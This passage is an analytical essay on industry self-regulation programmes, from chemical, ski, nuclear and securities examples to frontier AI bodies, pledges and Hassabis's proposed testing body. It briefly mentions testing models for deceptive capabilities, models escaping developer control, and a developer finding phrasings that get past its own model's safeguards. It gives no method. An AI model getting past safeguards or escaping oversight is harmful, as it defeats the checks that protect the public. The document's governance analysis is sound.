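Browser makers and card companies can enforce a standard because they control something other firms need. Trade associations rarely have such power over their members, but several have tried to get them to pollute less or have fewer accidents. Researchers have studied the American chemical industry's attempt most closely.

### Responsible Care

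In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of other chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

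The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. For example, a company could comply with the pollution code's provision for continuing reductions in waste by using less office paper.

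Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it expelled nobody. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of the same size and line of business.

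On this relative measure, members improved more slowly than similar non-members between 1990 and 1996. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. That is small for one year, but over six years it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

A second version of the analysis controlled for lasting differences between firms, such as an unusually dirty production process. Members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This version can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

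After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms that stayed out. Because the industry's toxic emissions nearly halved over the period, the programme might have seemed to be working to anyone who looked only at members' figures.

Members may also have differed from non-members in ways missing from pollution records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that affects whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes, and one candidate was conditions at the company's other plants. In an example from an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*,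 local pressure on Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey would make Responsible Care cheaper for Dow to join without directly changing anything at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline.

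The method assumes that Dow doesn't use in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, which is hard to believe of a large chemical company. But if Dow did use it there, the method would make the programme look better than it was, so this can't explain the bad result. The size of the effect is less certain. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis, but found a rise of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution per employee in a few. Neither the draft nor the published study found the average reduction the programme was supposed to produce.

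### Sustainable Slopes

The American ski industry launched a similar programme, Sustainable Slopes, in 2000. It asked resorts to commit to good practice on matters such as energy, water and waste. A few years later, High Country News reported that the programme had 177 member resorts and that researchers had criticised it for lacking outside oversight, specific performance standards and sanctions.

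Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied western ski areas during the programme's first years and found that members tended to get lower environmental grades than non-members. The grades, for 2001 and 2002, came from a coalition of conservation groups. The industry objected that the grades relied largely on the coalition's own estimates of the effects of resort growth and left out central parts of the programme, such as saving energy and water (SAM Magazine, 2004).

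The objection is reasonable, because a resort that plans to cut new runs through a forest will get a bad grade and also has a strong reason to want a green charter. Its grade would then explain why it joined, but not whether joining changed anything. Rivera, De Leon and a colleague returned to the question in 2006 with five years of grades and found that members did no better than non-members overall, but did better at conserving natural resources. More than 200 ski areas now endorse the programme, according to NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*.

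### Attracting the wrong members

In both programmes, members looked worse than outsiders almost from the start. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members in 1990 polluted more than expected for their size and line of business, and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Members were also larger and better known, which fits Olson's argument that a big firm may pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

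Adverse selection could explain the pollution. A programme with weak checks tends to attract the worst performers, because they gain most from its reputation.

Suppose an industry has five careful firms and five careless ones. If the public knows that every firm in a group is careful, each gets goodwill worth $10 million, and in a mixed group each gets proportionately less. Without a programme, nobody can tell the ten firms apart, so each gets $5 million. The careful firms then start a programme with dues of $1 million per firm. If only they join, each nets $9 million and the outsiders get nothing. But careless firms can pay dues too. If all five join, every firm nets $4 million, which is $1 million less than it had without the programme.

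Expulsion may deter careless firms less than one would expect. The first careless firm to join would get goodwill worth about $8.3 million. If expulsion only denies it that goodwill, the firm will join unless the programme is at least 88% likely to catch it before it benefits. If expulsion also costs the firm $10 million, perhaps because customers leave, a 40% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

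In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the membership of four trade-association programmes. They found that a programme tended to attract the more polluting firms in its industry unless it had explicit sanctions, such as expulsion.

Such codes varied widely, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. The textile industry's code was optional even for members of its trade association, and about a third of them took part. Many of the participants supplied brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes. The chemical distributors' association was much stricter. It removed three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and later removed nine more for refusing on-site inspections. By April 2000, inspectors had visited more than 120 distributors and found three that needed a second inspection.

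The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and a manufacturer could stop supplying any distributor that failed. Distributors were tired of being audited separately by every supplier and preferred a single inspection that all suppliers would accept. Nash thinks codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

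This makes it harder to tell what expulsion achieved. A strict programme might have cleaner members because it threatens to expel the others, or because careless firms in that trade are already losing business.

The high pollution of Responsible Care's members also has a simpler explanation. The trade association had existed since 1872, and much of its work was protecting companies from regulation, which probably benefited polluting firms most. Most of the 1990 members had joined before the safety programme existed, so their pollution isn't good evidence that they joined to use the programme as cover.

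Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They also polluted more than expected, but the relationship was only about half as strong. Adverse selection may well have been at work, but King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner firms were leaving during those years to avoid association with the dirty ones.

### Evidence that programmes can help

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it requires procedures and sets no limit on pollution, but under ISO 14001 an outside auditor must confirm that a certified facility has the procedures in place.

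Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of ISO 14001 in 2005, each covering thousands of American facilities subject to air pollution law. In one, certified facilities spent less time in breach of the law than comparable uncertified ones, and in the other, they reduced their toxic emissions faster. Potoski and Prakash called the standard a "weak sword" because facilities don't have to publish their audit results. If they are right, audits can do some good even when the results aren't published.

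Potoski and Prakash tried to allow for selection by modelling the decision to certify separately. Selection is still a serious concern because a company can certify one plant at a time and start with its best, whereas Responsible Care normally covered the whole company. Some facilities also risked losing orders if they did not certify. Nash reports that Ford and General Motors announced in September 1999 that their direct suppliers would have to certify, so pressure from customers may explain part of the effect that the studies attribute to auditors.

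The chemical industry later turned to outside auditors too. Its Responsible Care programme has required all members to get independent certification since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims some credit for the programme's reform, citing a government report on the influence of his research with Lenox.

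Even the older version of Responsible Care looks better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members had fewer accidents. To allow for selection, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a company to join without directly affecting its plants' accident rates.

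One programme could reduce accidents but not pollution because firms have very different reasons to care about the two. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on its neighbours. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. In the stability model's terms, a firm gets back more of what it spends on preventing accidents than of what it spends on cutting emissions, so sharing good practice may be enough to change its behaviour.

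Firms can also lose money from a competitor's accident. In a 1994 study of the stock market's reaction to Bhopal, Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that the shares of 47 other chemical firms fell on average, though they fell less at firms that had disclosed more about their environmental performance. In 2008, Michael Barnett and Andrew King looked at accidents across the industry and found that an accident at one firm hurt the others, especially if it did a lot of harm, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began.

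Selection of members is a smaller problem for that result, because it compares the industry before and after the programme. But at about the same time, in the late 1980s, the government began publishing each plant's toxic emissions, which gave investors another way to tell firms apart. Investors also care about profits, and a programme that persuades politicians not to regulate an industry can protect profits without reducing pollution.

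A firm that expects to suffer from its competitors' mistakes has a reason to police them. If the programme did protect firms from the consequences of one another's accidents, it may also have weakened that reason.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies have had much less opportunity to let safety standards slip. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. The law also requires every other reactor operator to contribute if damages from an accident exceed the responsible company's insurance.

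Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The institute inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. They watch people at work and look for bad habits as well as faulty equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare.

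Plant staff are probably more honest about mistakes when they don't expect them to be made public. But secrecy prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient, and it means that much of the pressure has to come from a small group of executives who know one another.

Nuclear operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The government requires plants to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO would have trouble staying in business.

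The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close. King and Lenox quote Rees, who calls it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency then inspected the plant itself and ordered it to shut down.

INPO's limits were clearest at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. According to Rees, INPO had criticised how the company ran the plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO rejected the company's first recovery plans as inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a damning letter that blamed senior management. The chief executive soon retired early, and the plant didn't restart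 until 1989.

The industry did something here that the NRC would have found difficult, since the NRC doesn't normally choose who runs an electricity company. But INPO had known about the problems for a long time, and the company's leaders gave in only when the NRC had closed the plant and it was earning nothing.

American nuclear plants did become more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s. Every operator belonged to INPO, so selection can't explain the improvement, but there were also no non-members to compare them with. Tighter NRC rules after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also have contributed.

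INPO had advantages that the chemical industry lacked. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer companies to deal with and that regulation limited competition among them. An electricity company with a local monopoly wouldn't lose customers by telling another company about its mistakes.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposal, oversees firms that compete fiercely. It took its present form in 2007, when an association of securities dealers founded in 1939 merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join a registered association, which for most of them is FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which employ over 600,000 registered brokers.

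FINRA writes rules for its members, such as what brokers must find out about a customer before recommending an investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most rule changes and normally asks for public comments first. Members fund FINRA mainly through fees. People from outside the industry hold more board seats than people from inside it, and FINRA reserves some of the industry's seats for smaller firms.

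FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar individual brokers. In 2016 it expelled 24 firms and barred more than 500 people. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, since the law requires membership. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's other penalties depend on this power. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't sue to collect its fines. A firm that wants to stay in business pays anyway, but one that has already left has much less reason to. A voluntary body that copied FINRA's schedule of fines without compulsory membership would have little power to make any firm pay.

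Courts have also begun to limit expulsion itself. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a company out of business without government review.

FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said was outside its authority, but FINRA's own 2009 review found that examiners had missed chances to investigate further. Direct government supervision did no better in this case, since the SEC also missed the fraud despite receiving detailed warnings.

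"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, provides more systematic evidence from FINRA's public records on financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

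Advisers with misconduct records who found new jobs tended to go to firms that already employed more such advisers. Even though firms must belong to FINRA, the worst advisers can still gather at the firms that most tolerate misconduct. FINRA has since adopted a rule that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside for claims against them.

The study doesn't show that FINRA is ineffective. Nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without it, and researchers could count repeat offenders only because FINRA publishes their records.

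### Which features went with improvement

| Programme | Who checked members | Main threat | Could firms stay out? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before reform | Mostly members themselves | Expulsion, never used | Yes | No reduction in pollution, fewer accidents |
| Sustainable Slopes | No required outside check | None | Yes | No better overall |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate | Yes, unless customers insisted | Better compliance, faster cuts in emissions |
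| INPO | Institute staff and industry peers | Higher premiums, action by the regulator | Hardly | Fewer emergency shutdowns |
| FINRA | FINRA's examiners | Expulsion from the business | Mostly no | Mixed record, no comparison group |

Members generally improved where someone else checked them and they had something to lose by failing. In his article for Tuck, King similarly concludes that effective programmes combine clear, impartial evaluation with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The main exception is the drop in accidents under Responsible Care, probably because firms had their own reasons to prevent them.

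But we can't tell from these cases how much each feature contributes. The programmes differ in at least five ways that could matter: outside checks, serious penalties, compulsory membership, the number of firms and the presence of a regulator. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and the table has only five programmes. INPO had all the favourable features, so we can't infer from its success whether peer inspection would work without the insurance or the NRC. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a programme that reduces emergency shutdowns might not reduce toxic emissions.

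A programme that changed one rule while keeping the same members would give better evidence. Responsible Care's move to outside certification comes fairly close, but the association also added a security code and began publishing members' results around the same time.

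## Membership and obligations in the frontier AI bodies

The industry programmes with the best results had outside checks and a penalty that members feared. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available, have one established safety association and a growing number of pledges and plans. Most of these lack outside checks, such a penalty, or both.

### The Frontier Model Forum

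Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the same six companies. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a track record on safety. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

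The first criterion excludes almost all organizations, including universities and insurers, however much they know about AI risk. Of the interest categories ANSI uses to assess balance, the Forum has only producers.

The safety criterion is more demanding. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also show that it reviews its models for safety throughout their lives and that a review may lead it to delay or suspend a release. This last requirement has much the same weakness as Responsible Care had, because a company can meet it without ever having delayed a release, and the criteria don't specify what result should stop one.

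The three-year funding commitment is sensible because it stops a company from joining for publicity and leaving when payment is due. The criteria don't specify the size of the contribution, a penalty for a member that later abandons its safety reviews, or a procedure for checking whether it has. The Forum could presumably expel such a member, but expulsion would not stop the company from selling its models.

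An expelled company would lose access to the information other members share. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI, and it published a progress update in February 2026. This shared information is probably the Forum's most valuable club good.

Safety findings are also easy to withhold. Suppose a developer finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past its own model's safeguards and would probably work on its rivals' models too. Reporting it would embarrass the developer and help competitors fix their products. If the developer says nothing, the other members may never find out that it knew. Rambus similarly withheld information about its patent applications from other members of JEDEC.

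Most of the Forum's other work is available to outsiders. In April 2025 it began a series of technical reports on safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, which started with more than $10 million from the founders and several philanthropists and awarded its first research grants in 2024. A developer that has paid nothing can read the reports and use the research. This free-riding does little harm, because six very large companies can easily afford the work. But the Forum has no published means of making those companies follow the practices they write down.

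### Hassabis's proposal and Amodei's alternative

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work the following month and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a body that would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models, and update those benchmarks as capabilities improve. It would then test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The rules would apply to both open and closed models, wherever they came from. The industry would pay for the work, and the US government would oversee it. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow.

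At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily. Axios reports that they would do so "up to 30 days" before release, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days. Under Axios's version, a developer could comply by submitting a model the day before release.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis would make passing them a condition of release in the United States. That would give the body a penalty as serious as FINRA's power to expel a broker. Few developers could do without American customers, and foreign companies that wanted those customers would have to take the tests too. Kahn notes that the rule would leave a large gap because it wouldn't cover a model that another country built for its own military.

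Until then, the main reward for taking part would be prestige. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would show that a developer mattered. He is probably right that companies would like the label, but it would mark a model as powerful, not safe. A developer that submitted a model would earn the label even if it didn't fix serious problems the testers found.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. He also called for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The plan seems especially important because developers that dislike a test can always argue that it isn't robust yet. A transition that depends on everyone agreeing that the tests work could therefore take a very long time.

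The proposal had unusually broad support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in it. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a body of this kind under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

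Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers a government agency. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, he compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, and it could block dangerous models from its first day. Altman proposed a third arrangement, an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. All three men want outside testing, but they differ on who should have the final say and how soon the testing should be binding.

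Anthropic later put its ideas into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

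Anthropic's draft would give the government less power to block a model than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft maker must satisfy the aviation agency before airlines can carry passengers in a new design. Under the draft, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to stop it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

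By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more in an essay covered in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, and to require developers to have outside evaluators working inside the company.

A federal agency has a clear advantage over a voluntary body because no developer can escape its rules by staying out. But creating the agency requires an act of Congress, and the companies were able to set up their own body without one.

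### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The companies first wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed. A draft White House order would have provided it, but Stan reports that the order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

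李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. The three companies decided to go ahead without the government, although some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with it later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

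What is publicly known about the plan comes mostly from unnamed people familiar with it. The Authority would have four main jobs:

- Support third parties that test models before release.
- Set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Define how developers' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice.
- Set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third job may be the most useful, because a developer that promises to take "appropriate" precautions before releasing a dangerous model can otherwise decide for itself what is appropriate. JEDEC's vague patent policy shows that such a promise may do little to constrain a company once money depends on it. If the Authority specified what each promise required, outsiders could at least tell when a developer had broken one.

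The working group hasn't agreed whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group think it has too few resources to do so thoroughly. The Center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. If the Authority does its own testing, it will gain expertise it can't get from other people's reports, but it will also be testing the products of the companies that fund the Authority.

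Membership is unsettled too. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models will probably fall outside the first round, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Many of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testing these models before release is especially important because the developer can't take them back.

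Most consortia separate writing a standard from deciding who must follow it, but this arrangement combines the two. An outsider that dislikes the Bluetooth specification can ignore it, because nobody has to build a Bluetooth headset. By contrast, a developer that crosses the Authority's threshold might have to follow rules that three of its competitors wrote before it could join.

The threshold could also let companies avoid the rules. Suppose the founders' models score 90 on a test of hacking ability, a rival's model scores 78, and only models that score 80 or higher must be evaluated. The rival can release its model without the delay and expense of evaluation, even though the model is nearly as dangerous. A threshold of 60 would cover that rival, but it might also cover small companies whose models pose little risk. The founders know the most about where the threshold should be, but they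 also have the most to gain from changing it.

Paying for the Authority should be easy. If it cost $60 million a year and the three founders split the bill, each would pay $20 million, which is 2% of a $1 billion annual AI research budget. But the Authority would get a third of its income from each founder, so an examiner who held up a founder's model would be putting the Authority's own budget at risk. FINRA, by contrast, can expel one of its 3,000 member firms with little effect on its income. More members would help, and so would a commitment to pay for several years, as at the Frontier Model Forum, provided that a founder couldn't cancel it after a bad result.

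The Authority's leadership will matter too. Candidates for chief executive reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The group has also considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for chair. Some of the people on its lists hadn't yet been approached and may not end up serving, but the names suggest that the founders want leaders whom both political parties trust.

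Paul Christiano, one possible scientific adviser, advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. His case shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to the industry. His knowledge would be valuable, but the Authority would need a rule about when he should recuse himself.

The Authority's enforcement powers are also undefined, as Stan points out. A founder could therefore break the standards and lose only some of its reputation. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. The Authority is a second body with founders and goals similar to the Forum's, which partly supports that criticism, although its planned auditing work would go beyond the Forum's membership criteria.

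### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, days after the first reports of the Authority. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company is to adopt controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models do what their developers intend. It must give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. It also agrees to an outside assessment and to review by an independent committee of its board.

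The six signatories are an odd group for a safety body. Nvidia makes most of the chips the others train their models on, so it can influence the whole industry, but it isn't mainly a frontier developer. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, so what an audit involves could differ across the six companies. The Authority's planned qualifications for auditors could make audits more consistent, but three of the signatories would write them for all six.

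The accord had no published deadlines until the administration met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA, each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by that date, a weaker promise than the others.

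Deadlines make compliance with the accord easier to check. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor did good work or whether the company acted on the findings.

The companies may also have joined to prevent regulation, as the factories in Dawson and Segerson's model cut pollution to avoid a tax. The threat of regulation looked weak in September because Trump opposed legislation and Congress was deadlocked. It grew in November, when Democrats made sweeping gains in the midterm elections and The Business Times reported that a safety law had become more likely. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, but he and the other signatories will have less reason to go further if the threat of a law fades again.

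### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it is meeting those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers risk assessment, outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents.

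By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign, because the European Commission enforces it against companies whether or not they have signed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign therefore still bears most of the cost of precautions, and it loses a convenient way of proving that it has complied. In the safety model, by contrast, an outsider does better than a member because it avoids that cost.

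The companies' choices don't line up neatly from one body to the next.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord | EU code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Members | Founders | Signed | Signed all |
| Meta | Member | Probably outside at first | Signed | Refused |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Members | Unsettled | Not among the six | Signed all |
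| xAI | Not a member | Unsettled | Signed | Signed safety chapter |
| Cohere, Mistral | Not members | Unsettled | Not among the six | Signed all |

Meta's record so far fits a company that joins any body that can't punish it, but it isn't clear that Meta chose to be outside the Authority. The companies' other choices are harder to explain by strictness alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies and six governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, but not Google, Meta, or the American and Chinese governments.

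The companies that signed the Paris call agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. Nobody has explained how these commitments will be enforced. Google had accepted the EU's code, which can be enforced with fines, so avoiding the stricter commitment can't have been its only motive.

Another set of principles followed on 4 December, when King Charles III hosted executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia at Buckingham Palace. The principles call for developers and the companies that use their models to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. According to The National, the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

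Because there are so many pledges, a developer can sign only the ones that suit it and still truthfully say that it supports AI safety. This is a form of forum shopping in which the developer doesn't have to leave one forum for another. Customers are unlikely to compare the pledges closely enough to notice which promises are missing.

### Who should write the rules

There is a good case for starting with a few companies. The leading developers say they want rules only for the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe, which would spare most start-ups the cost of testing. The companies that build these models also have much of the knowledge about how the models fail. A small group can agree sooner, and Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running within months because he expected dangerous capabilities to reach openly available models within 18 months.

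Besides making the "cartel" charge, Gomez objects in his essay for Cohere that the companies writing the safety standards would also decide how fast the technology should advance. His main historical example is credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as judges of how safe bonds were, but it published no criteria for how another firm could qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Gomez says there were still only three recognised firms 25 years later, and that they then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

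His history is slightly oversimplified, because the Commission recognised several other firms in the 1980s and 1990s before mergers brought the number back down to three. But the comparison still fits the Authority's plan to set qualifications for auditors. If only a few auditors qualify, and developers choose and pay them, a strict auditor may lose its clients to a more lenient one.

Gomez also has an interest in the outcome. Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, which might insist on a supplier with a recognised safety certificate. If Cohere's competitors controlled the certificate, they could make it expensive for Cohere to get one, even without meaning to. Axios makes a similar point about start-ups and open-source developers, which lack the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have. Cohere signed the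 EU code and the Paris call, which suggests that Gomez objects to who writes the rules and not to having rules.

Hassabis's original proposal partly met this complaint. He wanted independent experts to hold a majority of the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. That is better than a board of three founders, but it could still leave the industry with a lot of power. If companies held four seats on a nine-member board, they would need to win over only one of the five independents to get a majority. ANSI's usual limit for a safety standard, one third for any interest category, would allow them three seats. Who appoints the independents also matters, because founding companies are unlikely to nominate their strongest critics.

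Opening the Authority to every AI company would create other problems. A company with no frontier model could join to weaken the tests before it had to take them, and a large company could encourage its business partners to join and vote with it, as Microsoft's partners did in Sweden. The members would also still all be producers, so the people most likely to be harmed would remain unrepresented. Adding insurers, hospitals or power companies, which would bear some of the damage from an AI-assisted attack, would balance the membership more than adding another ten developers.

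The founders could also have a few specialists draft a test, then let a broader group read the objections and vote on whether to adopt it. This would take longer, though not necessarily much longer. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code, with contributions from more than a thousand participants, and finished about two months late.

The narrowest part of Gomez's complaint is the easiest to fix. The Authority could publish its criteria for new members and auditors before it opens, set a deadline for deciding on applications, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the founding companies.

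## What a shared safety test contains, and who may see it

An auditor who meets the Authority's criteria will still need to know what to test. A plug standard specifies measurements that any workshop can repeat, but testing whether an AI model is dangerous involves many more choices. Testers who choose differently can get very different results from the same model.

### One model, three results

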